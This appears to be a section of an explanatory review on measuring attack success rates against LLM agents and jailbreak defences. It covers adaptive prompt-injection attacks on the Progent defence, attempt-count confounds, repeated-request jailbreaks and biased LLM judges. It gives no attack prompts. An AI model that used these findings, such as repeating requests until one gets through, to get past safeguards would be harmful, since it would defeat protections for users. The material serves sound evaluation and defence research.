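Attack success stayed low with Progent under this adaptive attack, but the evidence is limited. The design implies about 160 cases per condition, of which about 37 succeeded on average without the defence, 6 with it, and 4 with it under the adaptive attack. The workspace suite can't show whether the defence works, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The mean under the adaptive attack had a standard deviation of 0.04 points, but the three runs repeated the same cases from 24 user tasks, so it doesn't measure variation between tasks. The defence also lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

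Narisetty and colleagues caution that the low ASR may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, and note that they tried only one adaptive design. They work for a company that builds security tools for agents, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

A significance test on a fixed set of attacks estimates the average ASR for attacks like those in the set, so its p-value can't settle whether a defence would survive an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker looks for whichever possible attack has the highest ASR against that particular defence. This highest ASR is at least as large as the average, but the average sets no upper limit on it. Adding more cases of the same attacks doesn't change this, as AutoInject's success against Meta-SecAlign-70B showed.

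A test with adaptive attacks is more relevant, but although one successful attack proves that the defence has a weakness, one failed attack shows little about others. Generalising to other attackers would require treating the attack design, not the case, as the independent unit. Suppose a share p of all competent designs would beat a defence. A single design then fails with probability 1 − p, which is still 5% when p is 95%, so one failure can't rule out that almost every other design would succeed. Even if 30 independent designs all failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 10% for p.

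### When two attack success rates are comparable

A statistically significant difference between two ASRs can also be meaningless because they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Adding patients would make the difference more significant without making it more informative.

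They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, so researchers should state what counts as a successful attack, the attacker's possible goals, and what resources and information the attacker has. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported ASRs accurately measure those quantities.

Comparisons often violate the first condition by giving attacks different numbers of attempts. One published comparison reported ASRs of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaks, but the first jailbreak succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. If each response independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

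Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified requests up to 50 times on Llama 2 7B and succeeded with 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study achieved 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the results suggest that repetition explains much of the jailbreak's success.

The attack success rate (ASR) after many attempts can't be calculated from the ASR after one. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive attacks in coding tasks, where the ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the ASR would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The gap suggests that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Researchers therefore have to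 use the same number of attempts when comparing two systems.

The worst result across Ahmed's 21 settings and the worst result across 2,328 attackers would also be different quantities even if the tasks were the same. Networks can be compared within Ahmed's study because they all faced the same settings on the same maps, and the simulator directly recorded whether an agent reached its goal.

Measurement validity is harder to achieve when a study needs a judge, usually another LLM, to decide whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true ASR, the expected reported ASR is

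α × (true positive rate) + (1 − α) × (false positive rate)

where the true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. With 1,000 cases per system, an unpaired test would give z = 6.3 and p < 10⁻⁹, although the systems are equally safe.

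The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In one published study of a jailbreak, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an LLM judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

The test cases can also be invalid. One study reported an ASR above 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in that category, answering would clearly break the rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. They recommend checking that every request is harmful and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.
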